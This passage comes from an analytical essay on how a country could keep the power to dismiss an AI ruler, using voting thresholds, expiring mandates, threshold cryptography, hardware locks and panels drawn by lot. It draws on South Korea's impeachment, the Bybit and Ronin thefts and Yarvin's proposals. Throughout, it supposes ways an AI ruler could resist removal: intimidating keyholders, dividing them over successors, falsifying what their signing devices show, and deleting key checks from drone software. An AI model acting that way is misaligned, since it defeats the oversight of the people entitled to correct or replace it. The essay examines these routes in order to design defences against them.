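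These figures assume that the holders err independently, which is doubtful when they read the same briefings. If all nine were always right together or wrong together, they would remove a bad ruler with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2 at any threshold, just as a single holder would.

In a milder case, a false report misleads every holder one time in ten, and the rest of the time each holder is right with probability 0.89, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The chance of removing a bad ruler is then 0.90 at a threshold of five votes and 0.84 at seven, while the chance of removing a good one is about 0.10 at either threshold. When the holders' errors were independent, requiring seven votes instead of five cut the risk of removing a good ruler from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 3,000. The shared source of error eliminates nearly all of that improvement. A second source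 of information would probably help more here than requiring two more votes.

### South Korea's two votes

South Korea used its supermajority rule for impeachment against a president who had just sent troops into parliament. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of the building, and tried to track the whereabouts of judges and politicians (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon for Abusing Emergency*). Martial law lasted six hours and ended after the National Assembly demanded it.

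Impeachment required the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 of its 300 members, so 101 members could block it. Yoon's People Power Party had 108. The opposition had 192 seats and needed eight more votes. DW's *South Korea* (2024) reported that when the motion came up on 7 December, almost the whole ruling party walked out and only three of its members voted. Fewer than 200 members had voted, so the motion failed and the ballots were not counted.

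The ballot was secret, but everyone could see which members of Yoon's party had stayed to vote. Leaving had the same effect as voting to keep him, so the party had little need to prevent anybody from voting, and one of its lawmakers denied that it had done so.

The party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, then announced that Yoon would be "effectively excluded from his duties" and would eventually resign, though he wouldn't say when. Until then, the prime minister would consult the party about running the country. The opposition replied that nobody had given Han the power to remove a president. The members who could block the dismissal were trying to govern through the man they had saved. The argument that whoever can dismiss a ruler becomes the ruler therefore also applies to whoever can protect one. Under a 7 of 9 rule, any three holders could protect an AI that the other six wanted to dismiss, in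 return for favors.

A week later all 300 members voted. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports 204 votes for impeachment and 85 against, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment* counts 12 members of the ruling party among the 204. The motion received four more votes than it needed. It suspended Yoon's powers at once, and the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president while the Constitutional Court decided whether to remove Yoon permanently.

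The court has nine seats, and removal needs six votes. Three seats were vacant, so all six remaining justices would have had to agree, as PBS explained. A single justice could therefore have blocked removal, which normally takes four. Lawyers also disagreed about whether six justices could issue a ruling at all, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court "Ongoing Discussion on Whether a 6-Member Panel Can Deliver Rulings"*.

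The acting president, Han Duck-soo, was unwilling to fill the vacancies, and the opposition moved to impeach him too (Al Yahyai, *South Korea's opposition moves to impeach acting President Han Duck-soo*, 2024). The Assembly impeached him, and his replacement filled two of the seats. The court later reinstated Han, although four justices found that his failure to make the appointments was unconstitutional (JURIST, *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president*, 2025).

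If dismissal requires a fixed number of votes, each empty seat makes it harder, so someone who controls appointments can protect a ruler by leaving seats empty, without bribing or threatening anyone. Requiring two-thirds of the sitting members would avoid this but could make dismissal too easy. With three of the nine seats empty, four people could dismiss the AI. Replacements should probably take office automatically, from a list drawn up before anyone knows which ruler will be on trial.

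On 4 April 2025 the court removed Yoon by eight votes to none, accepting all five of the Assembly's grounds. The ruling came 111 days after the impeachment vote, 38 of them spent in deliberation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unanimous Decision by Constitutional Court Justices* (2025). An article on the constitutional law blog ICONnect still calls the six-vote rule fundamentally flawed, because four justices, or three when one seat is empty, can overrule two-thirds of the elected parliament. No justice voted to keep Yoon, so the rule did no harm this time. One could reply that a slow second vote protects a good president against a parliament acting in anger, and that the delay matters little when the first vote has already suspended the president's powers.

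That sequence of suspending first and deciding later is worth copying for an AI ruler, provided somebody can govern in the meantime. But although Yoon's offence was highly visible, it still took eleven days to find eight votes in his own party, and he remained president throughout. An AI that expanded its power gradually, through pension formulas and procurement rules, would give its supporters no single event to react to. A two-thirds rule can also be avoided, as Peru's Congress did by treating a president as merely the speaker of parliament.

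### Ending the rule by default

A constitution could require votes to continue the AI's rule rather than to end it. For example, the AI's mandate might run for a year and lapse unless seven of the nine holders renew it.

A mandate that lapses unless renewed is, on paper, only another dismissal threshold. If renewal takes *r* of *n* holders, the mandate lapses when at least *n* − *r* + 1 of them don't vote to renew. Needing 7 of 9 to renew is therefore the same as letting 3 of 9 dismiss, needing 5 is the same as letting 5 dismiss, and needing 3 is the same as letting 7 dismiss. If holders are right 80% of the time and 7 of 9 must renew, a bad ruler loses the mandate with probability 0.9997 and a good one with probability 0.26.

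The equivalence between dismissal and renewal rules holds only if every holder votes yes or no on time. A holder who doesn't vote because of illness, indecision, fear or travel delays counts in the AI's favour under a dismissal rule and against it under a renewal rule. South Korea's requirement of 200 votes to impeach corresponds to a requirement of 101 votes to renew. If Yoon had needed those 101 votes on 7 December, his party's walkout would have ended his presidency. To save him, its members would have had to return and vote for him. The eleven abstentions and spoiled ballots a week later would also have counted against him.

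Requiring renewal makes intimidation harder. An AI that can be dismissed by five votes only has to frighten enough holders into staying at home, whereas one that needs renewal has to frighten them into turning up and signing. It also can't survive by sabotaging the delivery of a dismissal order, because its mandate lapses without one.

People often fail to stop something when stopping it requires them to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026 and was caught in its steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Many of these cases involved fabricated images or fraud, which an expiry date on the system would not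 have undone, and both models could have made the same mistakes. Still, the figure suggests that a system that runs until somebody intervenes will usually keep running.

Periodic renewal can't remove a ruler between dates. With yearly renewals, a ruler that turns bad just after one has almost a year left, so a country would want an ordinary power of dismissal as well. Shorter mandates reduce the wait but create more occasions for accidents and for extortion by the holders. With monthly renewals under the 7 of 9 rule, any three holders could threaten the AI every month with not renewing its mandate, and could later disguise a deliberate refusal as illness.

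### Signatures for the world's AI chips

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (Buterin 2025), he suggested building a secure chip into industrial-scale AI hardware so that the hardware would run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one body could stop the hardware by withholding its signature.

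The signatures would not name particular machines, so anyone who authorised one machine would authorise them all. Buterin wanted this because a government that orders a shutdown by law tends to exempt its own military. The aim was to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI approaching superintelligence began to look dangerous. He thought that the chips would do little harm to developers until then, and that having to get online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

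Buterin meant this as an emergency brake on AI development, but it can also be described as a way to dismiss an AI ruler. If all three bodies must sign for the AI to continue, any one of them can dismiss it by refusing. To be safe from dismissal, the AI would have to capture all three or learn to forge their signatures, while a hostile government could dismiss it by capturing only one.

The all-or-nothing design makes that one captured body less useful, because the government behind it would lose its own AI too. But it also makes honest people reluctant to withhold a signature. Removing one bad AI would also switch off the hospital systems and every AI that might replace it, so a bad ruler could get away with a great deal before anybody refused to sign.

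A small example of this occurred in the United States in June 2026. Perez recounts that the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, but the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July.

Buterin called the scheme a stopgap. He expected that whatever needs a supercomputer today would run on a laptop in about five years, where the signatures could not control it. This matters less for an AI ruler, because a country can refuse to obey an AI running on someone's laptop, provided the police and the ministries refuse as well.

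Perez considers similar proposals for processors that need regular authorisation. He agrees that they reverse the default, since the processors stop unless someone renews the authorisation, but adds that their value depends on who makes that decision and on what evidence. Existing laws often let the company that runs an AI system judge whether it has become dangerous enough to stop. Building the shutdown mechanism into the hardware doesn't help if the people who sign the authorisation each week still rely on that company's tests or on the ruler's own statistics.

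He would also make emergency orders to stop an AI lapse after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were needed. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming the system. This is sensible protection for a business that an official has shut down by mistake, but it would return a suspended AI ruler to power whenever the holders of the dismissal power failed to agree on an extension. The AI's allies would only have to stall. If both the mandate and the suspension can expire, the constitution has to specify which expiry takes precedence. A country that fears blocked dismissal more than mistaken dismissal should let the AI return only by a fresh vote.

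### A higher bar for those already in office

Hans Gersbach, an economist at ETH Zurich, makes a case for requiring incumbents in ordinary elections to win more than half the vote, perhaps 60%, while newcomers would still need only a simple majority. One reason is that officeholders can arrange things so that voters lose something by replacing them. VoxEU's *Vote-Share Contracts and Democracy* gives the example of an incumbent who postpones a policy's benefits until the next term. An AI halfway through rebuilding the hospitals would have the same advantage, even if it hadn't planned the timetable for that purpose.

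Gersbach and Müller's *Higher Bars for Incumbents and Experience* examines whether a higher bar for incumbents still makes sense when experience is valuable and dismissing an incumbent wastes it. In their model, an officeholder's results depend on effort, ability and experience. Voters see only the results, but they can predict the effort and so work out the ability. Candidates also differ in ideology, so an incumbent has to be able enough to win over people who dislike their politics.

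Suppose ability ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and experience makes an incumbent 20% more productive. For illustration, suppose also that effort *e* costs *e*² and that the two parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7 on a political scale from 0 to 1. With a 50% bar, voters re-elect anyone whose ability is above about −0.18, because experience makes up for being slightly less able than the average newcomer. A 75% bar raises the cut-off to about −0.02. The country then loses some incumbents it would have done better to keep, but officeholders work harder in their first term because they expect a harder test. Gersbach and Müller proved that the best bar in their model is always above 50%. It is higher when experience is worth more, because experienced incumbents are then popular enough to clear it.

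For an AI ruler, this seems to favour something like 7 of 9 to renew, since the AI would have a great deal of experience. But the argument depends on an incumbent that wants to stay, and a corrigible AI that doesn't mind leaving would not work harder to meet a higher threshold. It also depends on results that voters can trust. Most of all, it depends on a competent challenger who can take over immediately and without disruption, and there may be none. A higher threshold still makes it harder for a mediocre ruler to pass for an able one, an advantage Gersbach emphasises in *Higher Vote Thresholds for Incumbents, Effort and Selection*. According to VoxEU's article, however, a threshold set too high removes even incumbents of above-average ability.

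Gersbach has also proposed vote thresholds that change over time. In one version, which AEA's *Bound by history* (2020) describes, incumbents must match the highest vote share they have ever won for the office. An AI that all nine holders once approved would then need all nine at every later vote, so any one of them could end its rule. Gersbach suggests setting the threshold somewhat below the record, which would reduce this problem.

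Another version, designed for public debt, requires a larger parliamentary majority each year for a government to roll over emergency borrowing. If a good AI ruler needed five votes at its first renewal, six at its second and so on up to nine, and the holders judging it were right 80% of the time, it would have only about a 4% chance of surviving all five renewals. The rising threshold is meant to make a government repay its debt, but for a ruler it would amount to a term limit. A country might still want a term limit, because it would force the country to keep other people or systems ready to govern.

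### No dismissal without a successor

Germany deals with succession through the constructive vote of no confidence, under which parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one. The rule's drafters remembered the Weimar Republic of 1919–33, in which Communists and Nazis could bring down a government together but would never have formed one together.

Requiring the holders to agree on a successor makes dismissal harder without changing the number of votes needed. Suppose all nine holders want the AI gone. Four would replace it with a rival company's AI, three with an elected government and two with an older version of the same AI. Dismissal takes only five votes, but no successor has five, so the AI stays in office even though none of the holders wants it. The AI could encourage this split by praising a different successor to each group. Captors would also find it easier to divide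 the holders over the successor than to persuade any of them that the AI is good.

The German parliament has used the procedure against a chancellor twice. In 1982 it replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl. In 1972 the opposition thought it had enough votes to replace Willy Brandt with Rainer Barzel, but Barzel got only 247 of the 249 votes he needed. The ballot was secret, but most of Brandt's own deputies stayed in their seats and did not vote, which made it hard for any of them to defect unnoticed. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later wrote that the service had paid an opposition deputy 50,000 marks to withhold his vote, because East Germany wanted Brandt to stay in office.

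A mandate that lapses can't work with the German rule as it stands, because a lapse happens when the holders have agreed on nothing. Such a mandate needs a caretaker chosen in advance, who takes over automatically and governs until a proper successor is ready. This also removes the deadlock over successors, since a holder who votes to dismiss the AI knows who will take over. Under a similar arrangement in South Korea, the caretaker was the dismissed president's prime minister, and he refused to fill vacancies on the court that would decide the president's fate. To avoid a similar problem, an AI ruler's caretaker should not be a system that the AI built, trained or appointed.

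### When a mandate lapses by accident

Suppose the AI is governing well, all nine holders approve of it, and each has a one in ten chance of failing to respond to each renewal. Under a rule that lets three holders dismiss it, the AI stays in power because none of them votes to dismiss it. If it instead needs seven holders to renew its mandate, the mandate lapses whenever three or more fail to respond, which has a 5% chance of happening at each renewal. The chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is 48% with monthly renewals and 94% with weekly ones. If only five holders are needed, these chances fall to about 1% and 4.5%.

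Buterin's scheme would be fragile in the same way, even with very reliable institutions. If each of the three bodies missed one week in a thousand, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a quarrel over procedure, the world's AI hardware would stop by accident in about one year out of seven. A hostile state could also cause a lapse deliberately, and bring down a government without persuading anyone, by cutting off three holders' communications on the right day. A lost signing key would cause the same trouble at every renewal until someone replaced it.

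If the mandate lapsed by accident, the first people to suffer would be patients in intensive care, pensioners waiting for this week's payment, and residents of towns whose water pumps the AI controls. The nine holders would probably suffer less, and anyone with savings, a private doctor and a generator could wait a few days while the holders recovered their passwords. The people most exposed to an accidental lapse have no vote on whether the AI stays. They are also often the people a bad ruler would hurt most, so removing the expiry date would not clearly help them.

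Perez would oblige hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when their AI stops, enough to triage patients, authorise payments and supply water. The authority with the power to stop an AI would also need a plan that doesn't depend on that AI. He points out that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the leak the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to close things down in order. The same should hold for a government. When its mandate lapsed, an AI could first lose its authority to make new laws, command the police and modify itself, while the pumps and the payment system kept running under their existing settings and human supervisors. That would remove most of what makes a bad ruler dangerous without interrupting pension payments.

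A grace period would help too. If a failed renewal could be retried a week later, and absences on the two dates were independent, the chance of losing a good ruler by accident would fall from about 5% to 0.3% per renewal. A bad ruler would get the extra week as well, which is another reason to suspend its most dangerous powers at the first failure.

Without such precautions, one fatal accident might ruin the system. After people died because three holders were unreachable, the holders would start signing early, and might then let staff or software sign for them. The AI would still get nine signatures a month, but they would no longer be evidence that anyone had reviewed its record.

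## Dividing the power among several keys

Voting rules depend on officials to count the votes and act on the result. If seven of the nine holders vote to dismiss the AI but the interior minister declares the vote invalid, the holders have to find someone who will overrule the minister. A key scheme replaces the minister with a mechanism that can't be bribed or intimidated, such as a circuit breaker at a data centre. Each holder has a cryptographic key, in effect a very long secret number, and the mechanism responds once enough holders use their keys.

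The drawback is that a mechanism such as a circuit breaker responds only to the right numbers and can't use judgement. An official can make allowances for a holder who is in a coma, or refuse to act on votes that gunmen obviously extorted.

### Splitting a secret

The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the code that dismisses the AI is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. Each holder receives one of the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.

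Two points determine a line. If the first two holders meet, they see the line climb from 8 to 11 in one step, so its slope is 3 and its value one step before 8 is 5. The first and third holders get the same answer, since a climb from 8 to 14 in two steps also means a slope of 3.

A single holder learns nothing about the code. A line that passes through 8 at *x* = 1 could have started at 5 with a slope of 3, at 0 with a slope of 8, or at 20 with a slope of −12. Real schemes make all the possibilities exactly equally likely by using clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a prime. On a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, the shares are still 8, 11 and 14, and each of the 17 possible codes fits the first holder's share with exactly one slope. (A real scheme would use a prime with dozens of digits, so that nobody could guess the code.)

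For a higher threshold, the designer replaces the line with a curve. Five points determine a curve whose highest power is *x*⁴, so in a 5-of-9 scheme each holder gets one point on such a curve.

Rules more elaborate than a simple threshold are also possible. Gustavus Simmons worked on them at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* is one of a series of papers about them. For example, a country could write the code 5 as 12 + 10 on the 17-hour clock, then share the 12 among its judges and the 10 among its elected delegates. No number of judges could then dismiss the AI without the delegates.

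The scheme is weakest when someone creates the code, because whoever draws the line could keep a copy, and when two holders pool their shares, because everyone in the room learns the code. More advanced schemes avoid both problems. The holders generate their shares jointly, so nobody sees the whole code. Each holder then uses their share to produce a fragment of a digital signature without revealing the share. Five fragments make a valid signature on one particular order.

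Holders can also replace their shares without changing the code. Adding a line that starts at zero, such as 4*x*, turns 5 + 3*x* into 5 + 7*x*. On the 17-hour clock, the new shares are 12, 2 and 9. A thief who copied the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would calculate a code of 14 instead of 5. If the holders replaced their shares every year and destroyed the old ones, someone who corrupted one holder a year would never collect enough shares.

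### A lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) cancelled an election because of a lost key. Members had voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). They used Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three, so that no two of them could collude to read people's votes or decide the outcome.

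Then one trustee lost their part. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said nobody could recover the result. The IACR voided the election, started a new one on 21 November, and announced that in future any two of the three trustees would be able to decrypt the result.

The new threshold allows two trustees to collude, which the old one prevented. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and one recommended having five trustees and requiring three. Requiring three of four would also have stopped any two from colluding while tolerating one lost key, and a fifth trustee allows for a second loss.

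The association could recover because its members could vote again. If the holders of the power to dismiss an AI lose their keys, somebody has to issue new ones. If that requires the AI's consent, the holders no longer have the power. In a 5 of 9 scheme, the owners of the remaining good shares can create replacements by themselves if there are at least five, but not if there are fewer.

A key can also go missing years before anyone needs it. Suppose each of the nine holders has a 5% chance each year of losing their key without noticing. After ten years, each key is missing with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, and the chance that at least five are missing is about 27%. In that case, the constitution would still allow five holders to dismiss the AI, but at most four would have the keys to do it. If the holders tested their keys every year by signing a harmless practice message, and replaced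 any that were missing, the chance that at least five were missing just before a test would be about 1 in 30,000.

### Signing something else

The people who approved the largest cryptocurrency theft on record were all authorized keyholders. On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer from an offline store of currency to one connected to the internet. The transfer needed approval from at least three people, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, and the attackers altered what those people saw on their screens.

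Bybit got its approval software from an outside supplier, and earlier that month somebody had tricked one of the supplier's developers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said that all the signers had seen the correct address, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* repeats his account. But their signatures gave the thieves control of the store.

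The threshold worked as designed, but it couldn't help because every signer relied on the same software. Any additional signer would have seen the same false screen as the first three.

An AI ruler might have written the software on the key holders' devices. It could display a dismissal order while they signed a renewal, or tell them that a dismissal had gone through when it hadn't. The holders would need separate devices from different suppliers, each able to show exactly what its owner was about to sign. They would have one advantage over Bybit's staff, whose approval system could authorise many kinds of transaction, including a change to its own controls. A dismissal key only has to sign one sentence, so engineers could build a device that can't sign anything else.

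Annual practice weakens this defence because the device must also sign practice messages. A mining company that replaced the practice message with the real dismissal message could get the holders to dismiss a good ruler while they thought they were testing their keys. Using a separate key for practice would remove this danger, but it wouldn't test the real key. A day's delay before a dismissal takes effect would let the holders cancel a mistake, but it would also give a bad ruler a day's warning.

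### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. In 2022 players moved money in and out through a "bridge" controlled by nine computers called validators. Each validator had its own key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them, the same threshold as in the 5 of 9 scheme for dismissing the AI. But Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so anyone who broke into the company needed only one more key.

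The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO let it sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). The following March, attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and obtained all five signatures. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking group based in North Korea.

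Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine and set a long-term goal of more than 100 validators. Adding validators helps only if different people control them. If one company ran 40 of 100 and had permission to sign for another 11, a single break-in at that company would still give the attacker a majority. The higher threshold also brings back the risk of lost keys. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind. With a threshold of eight, two stuck machines are enough to stop every withdrawal.

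Counting the separate break-ins an attacker would need is therefore a more useful way to judge a key scheme than counting the keys. Nine holders of the power to dismiss an AI might come from nine different professions and still share a secretariat, a security firm or a make of phone. They might also lend one another their powers, as the DAO did, when somebody fell ill or went on holiday. It would be sensible to make every such permission expire automatically.

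Nobody discovered the theft for six days, and then only because a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Someone who copied five dismissal keys and didn't use them might escape notice for much longer. They could threaten the AI with dismissal whenever they wanted a favour, and the real holders wouldn't know. Copying keys can't block a dismissal, though, because the real holders still have theirs. To protect a bad ruler, an attacker has to destroy the keys or stop the holders from using them.

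### Yarvin's locked weapons

In 2008 the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed using keys to remove a head of government. In *Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008), he imagined a world of small sovereign states, each run as a joint-stock company under a chief executive with absolute power. Shareholders could have the chief executive fired.

Yarvin opposed democracy because he thought that rulers who need other people's approval have to win it with favours and lies. He thought ordinary dictatorships were worse, because dictators fear their rivals and turn to terror. He argued that a ruler whom neither voters nor generals could threaten would have no reason for propaganda or purges. But such a ruler might still be incompetent or mad, so somebody had to be able to remove them.

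He saw that whoever could remove the ruler might end up ruling. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* quotes his warning that a majority could organise and threaten the executive: "do this, do that, or it's out with Steve". He proposed giving the power to shareholders, because they all want profit. *Checked Power* (anomalyuk, 2016), a blog post by a sympathetic critic, adds that when a company has many different shareholders, their individual whims cancel out. Ferejohn's advice that voters judge an officeholder by the results for the whole country relies on the same idea. But anomalyuk doesn't mind if the shareholders are the effective sovereign, and writes that they should have the power, "All of it."

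Profit is a poor measure of how well a government serves people who don't own shares. Shareholders might dismiss a ruler that ran excellent hospitals at a loss and keep one that ran profitable prisons. Yarvin relied on competition between states to prevent this, since badly treated residents could move. According to the Substack writer vincentl3, early readers, including the libertarian Nick Szabo, objected that rulers of a sovereign state have entirely different incentives from company managers.

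Company managers leave when shareholders fire them because courts and police enforce the decision. A sovereign state has no higher authority to do this, so Yarvin proposed cryptographic locks that would stop all its weapons, from nuclear missiles to small arms, from firing without a code. The directors, acting for the shareholders, would have a higher-level key than the executive. If the executive refused to go, the directors could switch off the weapons of the units that stayed loyal to him. anomalyuk writes that shareholder control of a state "absolutely requires" these locks, but doubts that they are practical.

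Astral Codex Ten raises the objection that the executive could arrest the directors and torture the key out of them. Perhaps the directors could live abroad, or cryptography could conceal their identities and votes. But an executive who only wants to stay in office doesn't need their keys. If dismissal takes five of nine directors, the executive can prevent it by locking up five before they act. A mandate that lapses without the directors' signatures would make this harder.

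The other objection is that soldiers decide such conflicts, regardless of the codes. A code can stop a rifle from firing but can't make a soldier use it. Soldiers who disliked the directors' decision could stay in barracks, find older weapons or pay someone to break the locks.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a visit to airfields in Germany and Turkey, where American nuclear weapons sat on planes with foreign pilots, ready for take-off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors in Germany asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. The decision rested with one soldier, which understandably alarmed the visitors.

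The United States later fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, attributes the locks on weapons abroad to worries about the host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. The locks on missiles at home were meant to restrain launch crews, and senior officers had the codes. Locks can evidently take control away from the people who physically have a weapon, as Yarvin hoped. But these locks restrained subordinates on behalf of their superiors, and he needed locks that would restrain the person at the top. Locking a few thousand warheads is also much easier than locking every rifle in an army.

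### When the soldiers are machines

Yarvin's admirers expected automated forces. The archive of his blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, advertises *Patchwork* as a system with "invincible robot armies". An AI ruler might well have police drones, even if it has no robot army.

Automation weakens the objection about soldiers, because a drone does not judge whether the directors were right. If its software accepts orders only under a valid key, replacing the key changes who commands it.

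But somebody has to maintain the drones' software, and whoever can change it, rather than soldiers, decides whether the keyholders are obeyed. This is worse if the ruler can change it. A human ruler who wanted to defy the keyholders would have to win over thousands of soldiers, while an AI ruler that could update the drones would only have to delete the instruction that checks the keys. Soldiers' refusal to obey saved Peru's Congress from President Castillo, but a country with automated forces has no such safeguard if its keys fail.

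The locks would therefore have to be in hardware that the AI can't alter, and software updates would need the holders' approval. The holders would then regularly approve code they couldn't read, much like Bybit's signers. An AI far better than people at finding flaws might find one in the locks.

Automation makes the objection about coercion stronger. Human police might hesitate to arrest a judge's children, but an AI ruler could use drones instead. An AI that ran the phone network might also identify holders whose names the law kept secret. Having holders live abroad would still help against the ruler of a single country. Speed would also help, because holders can use their keys within minutes from anywhere with a connection, and arresting one would alert the other eight. The AI would have to seize several holders at once or cut off their communications first.

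A corrigible AI would do none of this, but it would still need a way to tell a genuine dismissal order from one forged by a mining company, and keys would provide it. Keys would make the most difference with an AI that wants to stay in office but isn't capable enough to break the locks.

### What the keys have to control

A key does nothing unless something in the world responds to it. The simplest thing for a key to control is the power supply. Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops the AI there, along with any hospital systems that share the building. This method fails if the AI has its own generators or a copy running somewhere else.

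Locks in the chips, as in Buterin's scheme of weekly signatures, would still work even if the AI had generators. They wouldn't affect chips made without them. And even if every copy of the AI stopped, its decrees would remain in force, so the keys also need legal authority. The law could declare that as soon as five holders sign, the AI's mandate ends and its successor may revise all its decisions.

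Cryptography can help carry this out. Suppose ministries, banks and police forces act on an order from the AI only if it carries a valid digital signature. A dismissal would cancel the AI's signing key, and any new decree would then fail the check. News of the cancellation would have to reach every office over a network the AI might control, so it would be safer for the signing key to expire every few days unless the holders extended it.

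The smaller AI systems that pay pensions or fly police drones would have to make the same check, and the people who maintain them shouldn't answer to the ruler. If only the drone systems skipped the check, a dismissed ruler would lose its ministries and budget but could still use the drones to arrest its successor.

If the same five keys control everything, dismissal is quick, but those keys become the most valuable thing in the country to steal. Using four separate sets of keys, for electricity, chips, legal authority and other systems, would make each set less tempting to steal, but a full dismissal would then need all four sets to work. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all four would work only about 81% of the time.

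Yarvin's directors could install a ruler as well as remove one, because they could choose the winner of a conflict by disarming only one side. Keys that only cancel the AI's authority and pass it to a caretaker chosen in advance would be much less useful to anyone who captured them.

Keys could greatly improve the chance of correcting a ruler that resists dismissal. Suppose a dismissal order takes effect only 20% of the time without keys and 90% of the time with them, and each of the other four steps has a 0.9 chance of success. The chance of correcting a bad ruler then rises from 0.13 to 0.59. The improvement is small if the AI is corrigible and would have left anyway.

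But keys don't help anyone notice that a ruler is bad. The validators' keys at Ronin gave no warning that anything was wrong. A key scheme may even make errors harder to notice if the country chooses holders for their skill at guarding secrets rather than judging governments. Keys don't provide a successor either, and holders who see no decent replacement may not use their keys.

### Who would command an off switch?

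The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default and wants governments to be able to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. This is broader than the power to dismiss one AI ruler, but it also needs people in command, and others would have reason to try to capture them.

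Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, several of which affect who commands the switch, including how to persuade different actors to help build it. Governments will probably want a share of the command or a veto in return, and each veto gives a bad ruler another way to block a halt.

They also ask how international a halt has to be, and how quickly. If an AI ruler could run only on chips in its own country, nine of that country's citizens might be enough to dismiss it. If it could move abroad, foreign governments would need keys too. A neighbouring government might then refuse to help dismiss a ruler that sold it cheap gas, or threaten to halt one that didn't.

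They also ask what emergency plan AI projects and governments should have. Such a plan would have to name a deputy to act if the usual commanders were unreachable or couldn't agree. That deputy would also be a target for capture, and an impatient one might declare an emergency too readily.

Barnett and Scher ask which computing hardware governments should monitor after a halt, and how to stop anyone from using it to break the agreement. Somebody has to command the inspectors, and if that were the government with the most to hide, an AI could be officially out of office but still running in a military data centre.

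Restarting raises the same problem. In their plan, the halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume safely, which might take decades. Whoever judged that it was safe to resume would also have a large say in which AI was switched on first, and so perhaps in who governed next.

Their ratings reflect some of this danger. They rate the off switch and halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in something bad, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate the lock-in risk as high if the US government instead races to control advanced AI alone. Sharing the command among several governments would presumably lower that risk, but each government with a veto could also stop the others from using the switch.

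## Choosing the dismissers, or the dismissal, by lot

The nine holders are easy targets partly because they keep their positions for years. A mining company can learn who they are, study their debts and choose when to approach them. Lotteries can make that preparation much less useful, and the country could use one in three different ways. It could draw a panel of citizens by lot and let the panel decide whether the AI stays. It could keep permanent holders but decide the matter by a lottery weighted by their votes. Or it could dismiss the AI at random, however well or badly it had governed.

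### Panels drawn by lot

Suppose somebody has captured 30% of the population, and the country draws a panel of three by lot, which decides by majority. Captured members control the panel if there are at least two of them, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 0.22. On a panel of 25 they would need 13 members, and the probability falls below 2%. Larger panels help because they resemble the population more closely, and most of this population has not been captured. For the same reason, if the AI has already swayed 55% of the population, a larger panel is more likely to have a swayed majority.

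| Panel size | Chance of a captured majority, 30% captured | Chance of a swayed majority, 55% swayed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 57% |
| 9 | 10% | 62% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 69% |
| 101 | About 0.001% | 84% |

In a country of ten million, bribing even 30% of the people would mean paying three million of them, far more than a briber could manage. A company that had bribed 1,000 people would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting even one of them on a panel of 25. It would do better to wait for the draw and then bribe the people chosen.

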